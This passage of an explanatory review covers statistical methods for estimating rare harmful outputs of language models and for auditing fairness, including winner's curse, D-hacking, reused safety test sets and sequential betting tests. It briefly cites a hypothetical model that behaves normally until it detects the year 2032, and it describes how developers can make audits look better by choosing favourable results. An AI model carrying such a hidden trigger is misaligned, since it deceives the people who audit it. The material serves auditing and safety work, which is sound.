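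They tested the method on requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to separate requests that would succeed at least once in 100,000 tries from those that never would. The method did this as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer samples, and better than importance sampling. But they measured performance by AUC, which depends only on how the method ranks the requests. The AUC would be the same if every estimate were ten times too low, so this evidence supports an auditor using the method to decide which requests to test further, but not trusting its estimated rates.

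### Rare outputs over many inputs

Other methods estimate how often random inputs, rather than a single prompt, lead to a particular output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked how often a particular token would be a model's most likely next token, given random inputs from a precisely defined distribution. They used very small models, with one to four layers, so that they could run about 4.3 billion random inputs and count the true rates. Some of their methods searched for inputs that produced the token and applied importance sampling. Others fitted a distribution to the model's activations (the numbers it calculates while processing an input) and extrapolated from it.

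Importance sampling performed better overall. But for the rarest tokens, the search often found no suitable input, so the estimate was zero. To score such estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a formula fitted to the true rates, which an auditor wouldn't have.

A model could also have a failure that no practical search would find. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. He argues that methods that use a model's internals are more promising for such cases than methods that use only its outputs.

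In July, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied a technique called multilevel splitting to the same small models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. The technique breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event could be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, their method keeps the simulated activations that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and continues from there. Because it approaches the target token gradually, it returned fewer estimates of zero than the input searches did.

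The best method depended on how the researchers scored errors. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting beat Wu and Hilton's older activation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the activation method did better because it tended to overestimate. A safety auditor deciding whether to approve a model might prefer the activation method for that reason, but would also reject some acceptable models because of its overestimates.

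Splitting sometimes gave estimates that were far too low, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to a poor fit between their assumed distribution of activations and the real one. Some simulated activations may not correspond to any text that a user could type. The true rates were also uncertain, since a token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs. The researchers describe their method as a diagnostic, not a way to certify that a model is safe.

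In September 2026, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues applied splitting to full-sized models using only the models' answers (*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*). They measured two kinds of waste: answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that repeat themselves almost endlessly. Each prompt was a string of tokens picked from a smaller model's vocabulary using a set of random numbers. They started with 1,000 prompts, kept the 100 that produced the longest answers, varied those, and repeated the process until enough answers reached the target length.

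For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the estimate took three steps, each with a probability of one in ten. In the last set, 33.5% of the answers reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated rate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 3.4 in 10,000. This took 3,700 prompts. Direct sampling with the same number of prompts would have found about one such answer. For GPT-5.4 the estimated rate was 1.3%, which direct sampling could have measured easily.

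Eshra and colleagues compared their method with direct sampling in four settings, running it five times in each. In each setting, the average estimate was within the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from direct sampling. They don't claim that the method is accurate at probabilities much lower than those they checked. The smallest rate they reported for any model was about 2 in 10,000, so the study provides no evidence about one-in-a-million harms.

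The estimates also depended heavily on the artificial prompts. Using a different smaller model to generate them changed the measured rate by a factor of up to about 60, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use. An auditor applying the method to dangerous advice would also need a grader that scores how close an answer comes to being harmful, because the method relies on intermediate levels that a yes-or-no label doesn't provide.

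*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (October 2026) proposes another alternative that doesn't require training a separate source and describes research on the whole problem as still at an early stage.

### What an outside auditor can use

Most of these methods require more than a chatbot's answers, which are often all that an outside auditor can get.

| Method | What it estimates | Access needed |
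|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | One prompt's harm probability | Model weights |
| Blending two models (Pernice and Aranguri) | One prompt's harm probability | Output probabilities of the model and of a less safe version |
| Extreme values, one fixed sentence (Jones and colleagues) | The most dangerous of many prompts | Output probabilities |
| Extreme values, repeated sampling (Jones and colleagues) | The most dangerous of many prompts | Answers only |
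| Input search or activations (Wu and Hilton) | The rate of one output over random inputs | Model internals |
| Splitting with activations (Parulekar and Liu) | The rate of one output over random inputs | Model internals |
| Splitting with answers (Eshra and colleagues) | The rate of a behaviour over artificial prompts | Answers only |

An outside auditor can use any of these methods on a model with public weights, but only the two that require just the model's answers on a closed model. Forecasting from 100 samples for each of 10,000 prompts takes a million answers, and most prompts with a harm probability well below 1% will still show no harm. Fitting the line requires about ten prompts that have produced at least one harmful answer. When Jones and colleagues had fewer than ten, they increased the sample from 100 to 500 answers per prompt.

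For the other methods, the auditor must rely on the developer to run the calculation. The auditor should ask for the individual weights as well as the final estimate, and for a trial of the same method on a more common harm that direct sampling can measure. If the developer reports a harm rate of one in ten million after a million direct tests found no harm, the audit should also give the rule-of-three upper bound of 3 in a million, which doesn't depend on the source or on a straight-line extrapolation.

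## Guarding against results chosen because they look good

A screener that selects 35% of the small group has a true impact ratio of 0.70 and should fail, but when tested on 40 people from that group, it passes the threshold rule about 31% of the time. A developer can raise that chance by testing several models and submitting the best one. If ten models all had this true rate and each was tested on a separate random sample of 40, at least one would pass about 97% of the time (1 − 0.695¹⁰). The best of the ten would have a measured rate of about 47% on average, an impact ratio of 0.94. This is the same winner's curse that occurs when an auditor picks out the worst group.

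Developers usually test all their candidates on the same people, so the results tend to rise and fall together. Suppose ten models all select the same 30% of the small group, reject the same 60%, and in effect toss a coin for each person in the remaining 10%. Every model still has a true selection rate of 35%, and any two disagree about 5% of people, within the range Zhang and Chu found when they retrained a neural network. On a shared sample of 40, at least one of the ten passes about 48% of the time. Trying more models could raise this to at most 56%, because even a model that selected every borderline applicant would select only 40% of the group. A shared test set therefore limits what the developer gains from the search, but the chance of a wrong pass with ten models is still about one and a half times the chance with one.

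### D-hacking

Black, Gillis and Hall, in *D-Hacking* (2024), named this problem after p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result. They trained four types of model to select men and women at equal rates, using 2,754 mortgage records from Boston and 1,000 German credit records. They randomly split each dataset ten times, into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and retrained every model on each split. The table compares the average gap over the ten splits with the gap on the split where logistic regression looked fairest.

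| Model | Mortgages, average | Mortgages, chosen split | German credit, average | German credit, chosen split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% | 8.6% | 3.6% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% | 8.1% | 5.0% |

Logistic regression had the largest average gap on both datasets, but a developer who reported only the chosen split could present it as the fairest of the four.

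The researchers retrained the models on every split, so the results varied both because the models changed and because the people in the test set changed. The German test sets had only 200 people. With two groups of 100 and selection rates near 50%, the standard error of the gap would be 7 percentage points. A model with a true gap of 8 points would then have almost a 40% chance of showing a gap below 0.8 points on at least one of ten independent test sets. Sampling noise could therefore explain much of the German result. It is less likely to explain the mortgage result, because those test sets had about 550 people. Under the same assumptions, the standard error would be about 4 points, but the gap on the chosen split was more than 13 points below the average, so some of the logistic regression models were probably fairer than others.

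### Whether a fairer model stays fairer

A search for fairer models can find real improvements as well as lucky results. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) separates the two by training many models on small subsets of a dataset and evaluating each on the full population, which removes test-sample noise. On many datasets, the models still differed much more in their selection-rate gaps than in their accuracy. Retraining alone can therefore produce a fairer model with little loss of accuracy. The paper also gives a rule for ending the search. After each new model, the developer calculates an upper bound on the expected gain from training another, and stops when the bound falls below a level chosen beforehand.

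The share of a measured improvement that remains on new data depends on the size of the test sample. Suppose the candidate models' true selection rates for the small group have a standard deviation of 2 points, and any two candidates give different decisions for about 5% of the group's members. On a shared test set of 40 members, the noise that differs between candidates has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. By the shrinkage formula, only about 39% (2²/(2² + 2.5²)) of the chosen model's apparent advantage over the average candidate should remain on new data. With 400 members, about 86% should remain.

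A model trained to satisfy a fairness rule still needs this check. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that such training methods lack formal guarantees that the fairness achieved in training will carry over to unseen data. They derive bounds on how much of that fairness a model could lose.

The same problem arises in court when a plaintiff proposes a less discriminatory alternative to an employer's model. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) argues that a court should judge the alternative by how well it is likely to perform in future, using held-out data where possible. Without such data, the court should ask whether the alternative could reasonably be expected to work on new cases, and be more sceptical of complex models than simple ones. Without these checks, the paper argues, a plaintiff could almost always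 find a model that seems better than the employer's. Liu and colleagues offer a formal test that presumes such an alternative does not exist until the data show otherwise. With few records, the test will usually leave that presumption in place even if an alternative exists.

Even a real improvement may not last if the population changes. Black and colleagues trained four models on Californian census data and tested them in California and Tennessee. All four had a larger gap in Tennessee, and one model's gap rose from 3.3% to 11.5%. The test sets held thousands of people, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the largest increases.

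### Choices of groups, metrics and exclusions

An auditor can also improve the result without changing the model. Suppose the screener selects 15 of 40 people in the small group, for an impact ratio of 0.75. If the auditor excludes three rejected applicants for incomplete forms, the selection rate becomes 15/37, the ratio rises to 0.81 and the screener passes. The exclusion may be defensible, but the auditor might not have thought of it if the screener had already passed.

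Multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, runs every reasonable combination of such choices and reports the full range of results. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, in *One Model Many Scores* (2024), applied it to 61,440 models that predict public health insurance coverage. They evaluated each model in 28 ways, varying whether they compared White people with everyone else or treated every racial group separately, whether they kept or dropped certain groups, and whether they used the full test data or one of six subsets, such as a single city. Their metric was the equalized-odds gap, which runs from 0 (no gap) to 1. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and 0 under another.

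These spreads are so large partly because some groups are small. When the researchers treated racial groups separately, the metric was the largest gap between any two, and the smallest group made up only about 0.01% of the data. An error rate calculated from a handful of people can easily be 0% or 100%, which pushes the largest gap towards 1. The results don't separate this noise from real differences between populations, but they show how much freedom an auditor has. An auditor should choose one main analysis beforehand and publish the others beside it, so that readers know if the verdict changes under an equally defensible analysis.

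### Reusing a safety test set

Developers of chatbots often run the same safety prompts after every change to a model. Suppose a model has a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and the test set has 3,000 prompts. The first run produces three failures, and the developer trains the model until it answers those three prompts safely. The next run produces no failures, and the rule of three seems to give an upper bound of 1 in 1,000. But if the training fixed only those prompts and close variants, the true harm rate has hardly changed. On 3,000 new prompts, the model would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures.

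Testing several versions of a model has a similar effect even if nobody trains on the failures. If ten versions each have a 5% chance of a clean run and their results are independent, the chance that at least one is clean is about 40%. As with the screener, using the same prompts for every version makes the results more alike, which usually lowers that chance.

*Uncertainty Matters* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2024) mentions a 2015 method by Dwork and colleagues for reusing held-out data without losing its statistical guarantees. The method limits what each result reveals, mainly by adding noise. It works better for accuracy than for rare harms, because the noise has to be large enough to obscure individual cases, and a safety result may consist of only two or three cases. Reserving new prompts for the final test is usually simpler. Black and colleagues suggest that regulators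 could keep confidential test sets for fairness and update them regularly. Safety auditors could do the same.

### Checking a deployed model repeatedly

After release, an auditor may check the screener every month and raise an alarm at the first significant gap. Each additional check increases the probability of a false alarm. If the auditor tests all the data so far after each of ten equal batches, a screener with equal rates fails at least once in about 19% of audits, instead of 5% with a single test. If the checks continued forever, a false alarm would eventually be certain.

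Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, developed a test that an auditor can check after every case and stop at any time. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that the model favours the reference group. Each round uses one new applicant from each group. Write 1 for a selection and 0 for a rejection, and multiply the wealth by

1 + λ × (reference applicant's result − small-group applicant's result)

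The auditor must choose λ, the size of the bet, before seeing the two results. In this example λ is always 0.5.

| Pair | Reference applicant | Small-group applicant | Multiply by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected | Rejected | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 2 | Selected | Selected | 1 | 1.50 |
| 3 | Selected | Rejected | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | Rejected | Selected | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| 5 | Selected | Rejected | 1.5 | 1.69 |
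| 6 | Selected | Rejected | 1.5 | 2.53 |

If the true rates are equal, gains and losses are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1 and no betting strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the auditor continues. Reaching 20 is therefore valid evidence of a disparity whenever it happens. After six pairs the wealth is only 2.53, so the auditor keeps collecting data.

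To test against a tolerance, the auditor subtracts it from each difference. With a tolerance of 10 points, the three multipliers become 1.45, 0.95 and 0.45, and the auditor breaks even on average if the model's gap is exactly 10 points. Chugg and colleagues' full version covers gaps in either direction by running two games at once and raising an alarm if the total in either game reaches 40.

The method still needs a lot of data. If the true rates are 50% and 35%, an auditor who bet the ideal amount would need roughly 130 pairs to show that the rates differ. Comparing each small-group applicant with the average result for many reference applicants would reduce this to about 65 small-group applicants. With the same comparison, showing that the gap exceeds 10 points would require about 570. In practice the auditor has to learn the ideal bet from earlier results, which requires more applicants.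 At 40 small-group applicants a year, even showing that the rates differ would take more than a year and a half.

Chugg and colleagues used credit, census and insurance data to compare a betting test with a standard test repeated after each batch. Without a correction, the repeated test produced far too many false alarms. Halving its accepted risk of a false alarm after each batch largely solved that problem but made it slower than the betting test. The betting test also worked when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds.

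Sequential tests differ in their guarantees. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) uses a likelihood ratio to decide whether a model complies, violates a 5-point tolerance or needs more testing, with a limit of 4,000 queries. The test found the violation in every run, after about 200 queries on average, when the selection-rate gap was about 17 points, but 70% to 80% of runs ended without a verdict when the true-positive-rate gap was about 8 points. The paper describes its stopping thresholds as practical settings without exact error guarantees. The test wrongly failed one compliant model in 2 of 20 runs, but the Clopper–Pearson interval for that rate runs from 1% to 32%, so 20 runs are too few to tell whether false alarms are too common. The betting test is the better choice for an auditor who needs a fixed limit on false alarms.

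### When the audited model changes

A one-off audit shows how a model behaves on the day of the test. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured how well such a result lasts when a company buys its model from an outside provider. Facchini asked language models to decide how much to invest in a startup, and varied the founder's name and university. One OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, was tested in September 2025, then again under the same identifier 12 months later and five weeks after that. Each test used the same 216 prompts and sent each one 25 times.

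The overall pattern of nine effects changed significantly over the year (p = 0.005). The advantage for founders from elite universities, for example, fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested, a significant change when Facchini treated every response as independent. But the responses came from only 36 founder names, and once Facchini clustered by name and corrected for nine tests, no single effect had changed significantly. The study therefore gives good evidence that the overall pattern changed, but doesn't establish which effects changed. In the five-week comparison, GPT-4.1 showed no detectable change, while the elite advantage in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88. Facchini repeated each model only once, so the rise could be ordinary variation between runs.

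The other three models from 2025 were no longer available in the same form. The results for DeepSeek's newer model show why a repeat audit should cover more than the original metric. Among founders who received funding, the elite advantage fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, but the gap in the chance of receiving any funding rose from 7 to 33 percentage points.

Providers' stated notice periods for changes ranged from none to six months. In both cases that Facchini could check, the provider gave three months' notice instead of the promised six. Google redirected requests for one Gemini model to its successor and announced this only in a changelog. A yearly audit, as in New York, can therefore be out of date long before the next one. Facchini recommends using a fixed version where possible, recording which model produced each response, and repeating the audit when the provider announces a change.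 Because some changes are unannounced, the employer should also run a sequential test between audits.

### Remedies, in order

The auditor should first preregister the audit by publishing a dated plan before seeing any results. The plan should specify the groups, metrics, exclusions, pass rule, sample size, stopping rule, and how the developer will choose among candidates. OpenAI's researchers preregistered their forecasts of harm rates. The plan can still change later, but readers will be able to see what changed. Facchini froze a plan for one part of the study, then changed the outcome measure and statistical tests to match the other parts, and reported both versions. The elite advantage was significant in 34 of 36 combinations of model and pitch under the original analysis and in 33 under the revised one. However, Facchini settled on the theory behind the year-long comparison only after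 collecting the data, so the comparison is weaker evidence for that theory.

The developer should then keep a final test set that nobody uses to train, adjust or choose a model. Suppose the developer picks one of the ten screeners and the auditor tests it on 40 new people. If the screener's true rate is 35%, it passes the threshold rule 31% of the time, however many candidates the developer tried. It passes the compliance test less than 1% of the time. If the developer changes the screener after a failure, the next test needs new people, so an employer with only 40 applicants a year may have to wait for next year's applicants.

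During development, repeating the split between training and test data shows whether a training method is reliably fair. The spread across splits matters as well as the average, but the splits are not independent, because they reuse many of the same records. For cross-validation, let ψ be the variance of the result from one held-out part of the data, K the number of parts and ρ the correlation between their results. Barrainkua and colleagues give the variance of the average as

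ψ × (1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K

With ten parts and a correlation of 0.1 (a common approximation), the variance of the average is 0.19ψ instead of 0.10ψ, so the true standard error is 38% larger than the ordinary formula gives. Repeated splits don't add people to the small group, and they test the training method instead of the particular model an employer has bought.

Finally, the developer should report every candidate model, including those that failed. If no new test data are available, the auditor can use this list to correct for the number of models tried. With ten models, a Bonferroni correction raises the compliance test's pass mark from 22 to 25 of the 40 people, which a screener with equal rates reaches only 8% of the time. The full list is useful even without a correction. Ten independently tested screeners with a true ratio of 0.70 would typically have measured ratios from about 0.47 to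 0.94, and a reader who saw all ten would have little reason to believe that the highest-scoring screener's true ratio was 0.94.
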